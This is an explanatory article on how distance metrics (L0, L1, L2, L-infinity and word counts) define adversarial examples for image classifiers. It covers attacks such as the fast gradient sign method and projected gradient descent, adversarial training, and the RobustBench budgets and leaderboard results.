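# Choosing a distance metric for adversarial examples: L2, L-infinity and counting changed words

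## What does a distance metric decide about an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, or built from scratch, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "car" or "dog". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and changed the pixel values so slightly that the results were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet then labelled the altered pictures "ostrich", although they showed other things.

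The altered photographs that the model labels "ostrich" are puzzling only because they are so close to pictures it labels correctly. To define "close", researchers pick a distance metric, a function $D$ that takes two inputs and returns a number, which is zero if the inputs are identical and larger the further apart they are. For images they usually use L2 or L-infinity, and for text they usually count changed words. The choice of metric determines which altered inputs count as attacks, and therefore which models count as robust.

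Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the standard definition as three conditions. For a model $F$, an original input $x$ whose correct label is $c$, and an altered input $x'$:

$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(x') \neq c, \qquad D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

The model is right on the original $x$ and wrong on the altered version $x'$, and the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the attacker's budget. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$.

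*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers drop the first condition and accept any $x'$ that the model labels differently from $x$. Others still define success by the correct label, so an input that the model already gets wrong needs no attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, the easiest attack changes nothing in 20% of cases. A targeted attack is stricter, because the attacker names a wrong label $t$ in advance and succeeds only if $F(x') = t$.

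The second condition compares the model's answer on $x'$ with the correct label of $x$. A mismatch is an error only if that label is still correct for $x'$, which the formula doesn't check. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the definition assumes small changes under $D$ don't alter the true class. Szegedy and colleagues assumed the same of imperceptibly tiny changes to an image, though they said only that these do not "normally" change the class. If the budget is too large, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the model's correct answer of "dog" would count as an error under the definition.

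### The smallest change, or any change within a budget

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, observe that once the classifier is fixed, the distance function completely specifies the attacker's problem. They have in mind a search for the nearest input that the model labels differently:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \neq F(x)$$

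Szegedy and colleagues set up a targeted search of this kind, using L2 as the distance and requiring every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result was a valid image. The exact minimum is hard to find when the model is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss on the target label (a number that falls as the model assigns that label a higher probability). They adjusted the weight to find the smallest change that still produced the target label. A distance found this way is an upper limit on the true minimum, since a better search might find a closer adversarial example.

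The other use of $D$ fixes a maximum distance and lets the attacker do as much damage as possible within it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gives a reason for preferring this. If an input only just crosses the decision boundary, the defender can catch it again by moving the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong. The paper's algorithm moves the input step by step in the direction that most lowers the model's score for maliciousness. Whenever a step goes beyond the maximum distance, the algorithm pulls the input back to that limit.

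Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget attacks and show how to convert MinNorm results into FixedBudget results. Suppose a search on four test images finds smallest successful changes of 0 (the model was already wrong), 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0. At a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeds on two of the four, so robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is 50%. At a budget of 1 it is 25%, and at 2 it is zero. A list of minimum distances therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, starting at the model's ordinary accuracy when $\varepsilon = 0$. A single fixed-budget test gives only one point on that curve and little information about other budgets.

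A robustness result can't be interpreted without knowing which metric was used. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the metric and budget claimed for that defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of L2 size up to 1.5, showing that it fails under small L-infinity changes that exceed this limit is useful research but doesn't disprove the claim.

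### Four ways to measure a perturbation

An image reaches the model as a list of $n$ numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Most of the distances in this literature belong to one family, the Lp norms, which turn the list of changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ into a single size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

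The number $p$ controls how much large individual changes dominate the total.

- **L1** ($p = 1$) is the sum of the absolute changes.
- **L2** ($p = 2$) is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- **L-infinity** is what the formula tends to as $p$ grows without limit. The largest change swamps all the others, so the result is simply $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- **L0** is the number of elements that change at all, whatever the size of each change.

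L0 counts the changed elements. The formula can't be used directly at $p = 0$, because $1/p$ is undefined there. Without the outer exponent, each non-zero term tends to 1 as $p$ approaches zero and each zero term stays at 0, so the sum tends to the number of non-zero terms. L0 is a distance (the Hamming distance of coding theory), and most papers call it a norm, but strictly it isn't one. Doubling a perturbation must double its norm, whereas doubling every change in an image leaves the number of changed elements the same.

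L0 also depends on how a paper counts changes to colour images. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and count a pixel as one change if any of its three colour values differs, because they think an attacker who could alter one colour plane but not another makes little sense. The maximum L0 for a 32 by 32 colour image is then 1,024. Sharif and colleagues count values, so their maximum for the same size of image is 3,072. This difference alone can make L0 figures from two papers differ by up to a factor of three.

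The choice of metric also affects what kind of change a search finds. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, minimising L0 favours a few changes of any size, while minimising L1 favours localised changes and also limits their size. Minimising L2 allows changes to be more spread out in exchange for being smaller, and minimising L-infinity favours a change spread evenly over the whole input, with the lowest possible magnitude.

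### One pixel against all of them

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One attacker might turn a single black pixel white. Another might move every value in the image by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale and which Cinà and colleagues give as an example of a predefined budget. A third might shift every value in a 4 by 4 patch by 0.25.

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
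|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A 4 by 4 patch shifted by 0.25 | 16 | 12 | 1.73 | 0.25 |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

For the single pixel, three values each change by 1, so L1 is 3 and L2 is $\sqrt{3}$. For the whole image, L1 is $3{,}072 \times 8/255$ and L2 is $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 8/255$.

The three perturbations have almost the same L2 size, but they look like a white dot, a blotch, and a faint grain or change of brightness across the whole image. The dot is the smallest in L0 and the whole-image change is the largest, at 1,024 times the dot's size. The order reverses in L-infinity, where the dot is about 32 times the size of the whole-image change. An L2 budget of 1.74 therefore allows all three, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows only the whole-image change and an L0 budget of one pixel allows only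 the dot.

None of the four measures depends on the position or sign of the changes. Every figure in that row would stay the same if we scattered the patch's sixteen pixels across the image, or brightened half of them and darkened the rest.

The relation between L2 and L-infinity holds generally, and it takes one line to derive. The sum of the squared changes is at least as big as its largest term, and no bigger than $n$ copies of that term:

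$$\max_i \delta_i^2 \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2 \;\leq\; n \cdot \max_i \delta_i^2$$

Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\leq\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\leq\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality becomes an equality if only one value changes, and the right one does if every value changes by the same amount. For the small colour image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.4.

A robustness result under one metric therefore implies a result under the other, but the implied guarantee can be much weaker. Every perturbation within 8/255 in L-infinity has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so a model that withstands everything up to 1.74 in L2 also withstands all of those. But withstanding 8/255 in L-infinity guarantees robustness only up to 0.031 in L2, which is 55 times smaller than 1.74. This factor grows with the size of the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{n}$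 is about 388, and shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of roughly 12. An L2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

Some papers remove the dependence on size by averaging. Szegedy and colleagues searched using ordinary L2 distance but reported distortion as a root mean square, which is L2 divided by $\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ pixels. They gave an average minimum distortion of 0.058 for one small network that reads handwritten digits. Those images have 784 pixels, so the 0.058 has to be multiplied by 28, giving about 1.6, before it can be compared with another paper's L2 figure.

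These calculations assume that values can change by small amounts. Kantchelian and colleagues note that if each feature can only be 0 or 1, L1 and L2 give no more information than L0, and L-infinity equals 1 for any change. Text is similar because a language model reads it as a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token either stays the same or is replaced by a different one. Counting the changes is the natural option left, and Biggio and colleagues had already given the example of a spammer who can alter only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning.

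### Three things that "small" can mean

A metric measures the size of a change, but calling that change "small" is a claim about how people would judge it. Sharif and colleagues remark that similarity is ambiguous, since two images might count as similar merely because both contain the colour blue. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attacks by what the attacker is allowed to do, and their categories separate three properties that papers often conflate.

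Someone who compares the original image $x$ with the changed image $x'$ may be unable to tell them apart. Whether they can depends on the observer as well as the images. Gilmer and colleagues mention how long the person has to decide and whether they have any motive to look for differences.

An input can also be unremarkable on its own, so that someone who never sees the original takes it for an ordinary picture or message. One of their examples is a disguise that has to get past security guards who do not know the wearer's face. The wearer may look nothing like their usual self, as long as they look like an ordinary person. An input of this kind does not need an original, and without one $D(x, x')$ is undefined.

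Finally, a change can be label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same whether or not anyone notices the change. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture or adds a wide border to get past a copyright detector. Viewers can see that the picture has changed but do not mind, because it is still the same match.

The first property nearly implies the other two. If nobody can tell $x'$ from $x$, people will give both the same label and find both equally ordinary. Neither of the other two implies the first. A road sign covered in stickers keeps its meaning but looks odd. Neatly closing the loops of a handwritten 3 turns it into a normal-looking 8.

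The formal definition requires only that the input's correct label stay the same, because otherwise the model's new answer might not be a mistake. Much of the literature justifies its budgets by the much stronger claim that nobody would notice the change. A budget small enough to keep changes unnoticeable excludes many that would preserve the label. If the budget only has to preserve the label, it may allow changes that anyone can see.

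## Why did L2 and L-infinity become the standard for images?

L2 came first because it suited the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran in 2013. L-infinity overtook it within five years, largely because it led to an attack fast enough to repeat throughout a model's training. The original argument for L-infinity was based on how computers store images, not on what people can see in them. Many later papers used one of the two because earlier papers had, and benchmarks made particular limits on perturbation size the default.

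### An argument from rounding

Szegedy and colleagues ran their L2 search with an optimiser that Carlini and Wagner identify as L-BFGS, which relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value, that give how fast some quantity changes as that value changes. The search penalised squared L2 distance, which has a simple gradient because the slope for each pixel value is twice that value's current change from the original. L-infinity distance is awkward for this method because its slope is zero for every value except the one with the largest change.

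A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the case for L-infinity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so the format discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every element of a perturbation is smaller than that, they argue, it makes no sense for a classifier to treat the perturbed image differently from the original. This condition applies to each value separately, as an L-infinity limit does.

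The argument from precision supports the choice of metric much better than it supports the budgets that researchers went on to use. Saving an image as an ordinary 8-bit file erases any attack that changes every value by less than half a step, because rounding returns each value to the original. An attack has to be larger than that to survive in a file, and the argument no longer applies once the changes reach one full step.

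Changing pixel values by one full step is often enough to fool an undefended model. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a perturbation equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit encoding. Carlini and Wagner also fooled the classifier Inception v3 by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change they say nobody could see.

But Goodfellow and colleagues also used a budget of 0.25, or about 64 steps, in experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. They argued that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with values that vary over a range 0.5 wide, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. This argument is about preserving the label rather than the precision of the file, and it depends on the images being almost black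 and white.

### Why many small changes add up

The same paper gives a mathematical reason why small L-infinity changes can do so much damage. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are $w$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants to make this as large as the budget allows. Under L-infinity, each value can move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the best attack moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights.

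Under L1, the absolute changes can sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Each unit of change gains most where the weight is largest in absolute value, so the best attack changes only that input value and gains $\varepsilon \max_i |w_i|$. Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $w \cdot \delta \leq \|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The best attack is therefore a scaled copy of the weights, and it gains $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$.

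All three are cases of one rule, which holds for any $p$ from 1 to infinity:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Mathematicians call $\|w\|_q$ the dual norm of $\|w\|_p$. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. For a model with three inputs and weights $w = (3, -2, 1)$, the rule gives:

| Budget of size $\varepsilon$ in | Best perturbation | Gain in score | L2 size of the perturbation |
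|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\varepsilon\,(1, -1, 1)$ | $6\varepsilon$ | $1.73\varepsilon$ |
| L2 | $\varepsilon\,(0.80, -0.53, 0.27)$ | $3.74\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| L1 | $\varepsilon\,(1, 0, 0)$ | $3\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The L-infinity attack has the largest gain because the same $\varepsilon$ is a looser limit in L-infinity than in L2, and looser in L2 than in L1. It isn't the most efficient of the three, since per unit of L2 size its perturbation gains $6/1.73 = 3.46$, less than the L2 attack's 3.74.

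What makes L-infinity attacks so damaging to image models is the number of inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the gain is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to the number of values $n$ although no single value moves any further. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. With the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, the attack can shift the score by 0.96. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values, and the same budget shifts the score by 47. With a fixed L2 budget the gain would grow only with the square root of $n$, so it would be 7 times larger for the bigger image, and with a fixed L1 budget it would not grow at all. (This assumes that the weights stay the same size as the image grows. In a real model they may shrink.)

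Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the small image's score typically changes by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the change from the best attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that their original digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

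### The fast gradient sign method

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Let $J(x)$ be the model's loss on an image $x$ with its correct label. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

$$J(x + \delta) \approx J(x) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise $g \cdot \delta$. This is the linear problem again, with $g$ in place of $w$, and the L-infinity answer is

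$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It computes one gradient, which the network's training software can already do, and takes one step. For a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner give the same formula with a minus sign and the loss measured on the label the attacker wants.

The same derivation gives the L2 version, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues called it the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Either metric therefore allows an attack that takes little computation, though the L-infinity version happened to come first.

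On a linear classifier, the method finds the worst possible perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with a budget of 0.25. The method also worked on nonlinear networks, where it only approximates the worst perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, a network misclassified 87.15% of images altered with a budget of 0.1. Preprocessing had changed the scale of the pixel values, so that budget isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

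For adversarial training, speed mattered more than finding the closest adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that training on adversarial examples could help a network, but their search was too slow to run repeatedly during training. A one-step attack was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples against the model as it learned.

### Many small steps

The gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so the best direction at the start of a single large step may no longer be the best at the edge of the budget. Carlini and Wagner credit Kurakin and colleagues with a refinement that takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

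Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a general method of training around this idea. They wrote robustness as a contest between the model's parameters $\theta$ and the attacker:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss $L$ on image $x$ with label $y$. In the outer part, training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of these worst losses. Their formula works with any set of allowed perturbations. They chose L-infinity because others had recently studied it as a natural option, citing Goodfellow and colleagues, and they called better measures of perceptual similarity an important topic for future work.

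For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right)$$

Each round takes a step of size $\alpha$ that increases the loss and then, as Biggio and colleagues' earlier algorithm does, pulls the image back if it has gone over budget. The projection $\Pi$ finds the nearest permitted image. (The attacker is climbing, so "descent" is a slightly confusing name. It refers to the negative of the loss.)

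The projection depends on the metric. Suppose the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a step has produced the perturbation $(0.5, -0.4, 0.1)$.

- **L-infinity:** cut off each change at $\pm\varepsilon$. The result is $(0.3, -0.3, 0.1)$.
- **L2:** if the perturbation is too long, shrink all of it by the same factor. Its L2 size is 0.648, so the factor is $0.3/0.648 = 0.463$ and the result is $(0.23, -0.19, 0.05)$.
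- **L1:** reduce the magnitude of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the magnitudes add up to $\varepsilon$. Here that amount is 0.3 and the result is $(0.2, -0.1, 0)$.
- **L0:** keep the largest changes, up to the number that the budget allows, and undo the rest. With a budget of one changed value, the result is $(0.5, 0, 0)$.

The attack must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Setting any value outside this range to the nearest limit can't make the perturbation exceed the budget, because the original value was inside the range and the adjustment moves the pixel closer to it.

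L-infinity is the easiest of these to run. Its projection treats each value independently, and its sign step moves every value by exactly $\alpha$ even where the gradient is tiny. Mądry and colleagues say they use sign steps because this makes the step size easier to choose. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01, which could move a value by up to 0.4 in total, enough to get from the original image to the limit of 0.3.

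A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues took individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, but they said a few isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist.

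The trained networks were far more robust than earlier ones, at least under the metric they were trained on. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with only the single-step attack would have given a robust accuracy of 56.1%, about ten points too high. Networks trained against the single-step attack at large budgets learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to the iterative one.

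### Goodfellow's table of digits

By 2018 most research on adversarial examples used L-infinity, according to Goodfellow (2018) in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture. Besides the argument about pixel precision, there is his defense of the choice, which starts from the view that a budget exists to let researchers reuse labels. They know the correct label of a test image and want to assume that every image within some distance of it has the same label, so they can mark the model's answers without asking a person. A good metric for this purpose gives a large distance when the class changes and a small distance when it doesn't. He considers it less important whether anyone notices the change.

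For each metric, he found the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then measured a digit with random noise added, which anyone can still read.

| Comparison | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair in L0 (a 3 and a 7) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| Closest pair in L1 (a 7 and a 9) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
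| Closest pair in L2 (a 4 and a 9) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest pair in L-infinity (a 4 and a 9) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with uniform noise up to 0.3 | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the original, while a 4 and a 9 can be only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget large enough to include the noise would also let the attacker turn one digit into another. In L-infinity, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 away from the original, while the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow's explanation is that an L-infinity limit stops the attacker from concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels, which is how one would draw or erase a stroke of ink.

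The table also limits the budgets. If two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, the point halfway between them is within $d/2$ of both, and it can't have both labels. A budget that preserves every label must therefore be less than half the distance between the closest pair. For these digits, that limit is 0.38 in L-infinity and about 1.4 in L2. The usual MNIST L-infinity budget of 0.3 is only a little below its limit. A perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by the full 0.3 has an L2 size of 8.4, six times the L2 limit, so the L-infinity budget allows large changes that no label-preserving L2 budget could.

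This argument works well for MNIST but is weaker for images in general. Uniform noise spreads its changes evenly, so L-infinity measures it as small. L-infinity would do badly on a readable digit with one stray white dot, since a single pixel going from black to white gives the maximum distance of 1. Goodfellow acknowledges that L0 and L1 do better in other examples and says he mainly wants to discourage L2. MNIST is also unusual in having nearly pure white strokes on a black background, so changing a digit's class generally means changing some pixels by almost the full range. In a photograph with soft shading, two classes can differ without such a large change to any one pixel.

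His objection also applies only to large L2 budgets. A small enough budget preserves labels but covers fewer images. L2 remained in use, and robustness is often easier to prove for it, an advantage the table doesn't measure.

### How a choice became a convention

In 2016, before Mądry and colleagues published their method, Carlini and Wagner built new attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. They chose these metrics because almost all existing work used one of the three, and they declined to say which was best. They accepted that no metric matches human perception perfectly and left the search for a better one to others.

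Carlini and Wagner also wanted to break defensive distillation, a way of training a network that had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its inventors had argued that it was secure under L0 and L-infinity, so Carlini and Wagner needed attacks under the same metrics to refute this claim. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. This is a sensible reason to use someone else's metric, but it also helps to explain how a metric can stay in use after the argument for it no longer holds. Researchers build defences using the metric of existing attacks, and others then use the same metric to attack those defences.

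L0 also had advocates, including Papernot and colleagues, who invented defensive distillation, but it is harder to combine with gradients. A gradient approximates the effect of a small change, whereas an attacker who may alter only a few pixels has to change them a lot and must also choose which ones. Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 attack as the first that could produce a chosen wrong label on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues had done this under L2 three years earlier.

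In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured attacks with a norm on the pixel values. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had. Another 20% assumed, without offering evidence, that the norms match human perception well, and the rest gave no justification. This split is less certain than the count of 27, because the paper gives only percentages and deciding why researchers chose a metric takes some judgement. Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption on people and found that no pixel norm matched human perception well.

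Researchers have a good reason to follow precedent even if they have doubts about the standard metrics. A new defence is only comparable with an old one if both are tested with the same metric and budget, so a researcher who picks a better metric can't show progress over earlier defences.

### Budgets set by a benchmark

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, made the standard explicit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) started with L-infinity and L2 because researchers had studied these settings most. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, they fixed the budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. On ImageNet they used 4/255 for L-infinity. They took these thresholds from earlier work, in which researchers intended the correct label to stay the same throughout the permitted region. They describe robustness to such small changes as necessary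 but not sufficient.

A sensible L-infinity budget has a hard upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier could recover the label. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of that limit. Between the lower limit set by the image file's precision and this upper limit, the choice of budget is mostly a matter of judgement and precedent.

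Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows changes that the other forbids. The L2 budget is much stricter for changes spread over the whole image. An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over all 3,072 values can change each by only 2.3/255, while the L-infinity budget allows 8/255 everywhere. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, or about 127/255, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

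RobustBench scores a model by running AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each of which tries only the images that the earlier ones failed on. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step sizes and differ in the loss they maximise. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are misleading. The score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy because a better attack might exist, so the ranking also records the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved.

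*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026, of which 166 are in L-infinity rankings and only 20 are in the L2 ranking. The newest dates from 2024. The table gives the leading result in each ranking. The figures for the L-infinity rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from RobustBench, and the other two come from Bunzel.

| Images | Metric and budget | Models | Best robust accuracy | Same model without attack |
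|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The CIFAR-10 leader under L-infinity comes from a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, and the CIFAR-100 leader from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists both in first place. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially from Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, even against stronger attacks, but a model with the best known defence still gets about a quarter of the images wrong at a budget of 8/255.

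The higher score under L2 is weak evidence that L2 attacks are easier to defend against, because the budgets differ in difficulty. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the L2 ranking and 7.6 points in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking. He attributes the smaller drop under L2 to its weaker budget.

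The L2 and ImageNet figures in the table (87.28% and 62.12%) also need some caution. Both belong to models that use MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. RobustBench shows a similar drop for a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The L2 and ImageNet figures come from AutoAttack alone, and an adapted attack could well lower them by a similar amount.

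## How do results change when an image attack is measured in another norm?

A robustness score gives little information about norms other than the one tested. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a digit classifier against L-infinity attacks, and it kept 91.1% accuracy under them. Under L1 attacks its accuracy was 12.1%, slightly below the 12.4% of an undefended network. Attacks under different norms alter an image in very different ways, so training against one can leave a network unprepared for another.

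### Where each norm puts the change

Each step of an iterative attack on a neural network solves the linear problem again with the current gradient. As in the linear model, L-infinity attacks therefore change every value, while L1 attacks concentrate on a few. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this makes the L1 version of projected gradient descent very slow, because each step changes only one of the 3,072 values in a small colour image.

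Their replacement, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), changes every value whose gradient is among the largest few per cent. If the cut-off is the top 1%, each step changes about 31 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, all by the same amount. A projection then brings the total change back within the L1 budget.

When $p$ is between 1 and 2, the best attack is between the L1 and L2 attacks. For the linear model with weights $(3, -2, 1)$, the best attack at $p = 1.5$ changes the three values by amounts in the ratio 9:4:1, compared with 3:2:1 under L2.

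Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect on nine image classifiers and four datasets, varying $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. The same $\varepsilon$ allows different amounts of damage at each $p$, so they chose each $\varepsilon$ to cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value. They scored the perturbations for sparsity, using two indices of how unequally the change is distributed, and for smoothness, using measures such as how much blurring altered them.

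Smoothness rose with $p$ until $p$ reached about 1.4 and then levelled off, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise, meaning the value of $p$ whose lowest score across the five measures was highest, was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. It was around 1.3 for convolutional networks, and mostly higher and more varied for transformers. This definition of "best" treats sparsity and smoothness as equally desirable. Nobody looked at the images to judge whether these perturbations were harder to see.

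Oddly, the perturbations were sparsest at around $p = 1.3$ instead of at $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to using different attack algorithms for $p = 1$ and $p > 1$, so the peak in sparsity may have little to do with the norm itself.

### Searching for the fewest pixels

L0 attacks pose a combinatorial problem. An attacker who may recolour five pixels of a 32 by 32 image can choose them in about 9.3 trillion ways, and must then pick a colour for each. There are too many combinations to try, and gradients are only a rough guide to the effect of such large changes.

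One shortcut is to build up the set of pixels gradually. JSMA, the saliency-map attack by Papernot and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate how much changing each pixel would raise the target label's score and lower the others. It changes the pixels with the largest estimated effect, recomputes the estimates and repeats until the label flips. The one-pixel attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, each a position and a colour, combines them to make new ones and retains those that mislead the model most. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts from a successful attack that changes many pixels and restores those that matter least.

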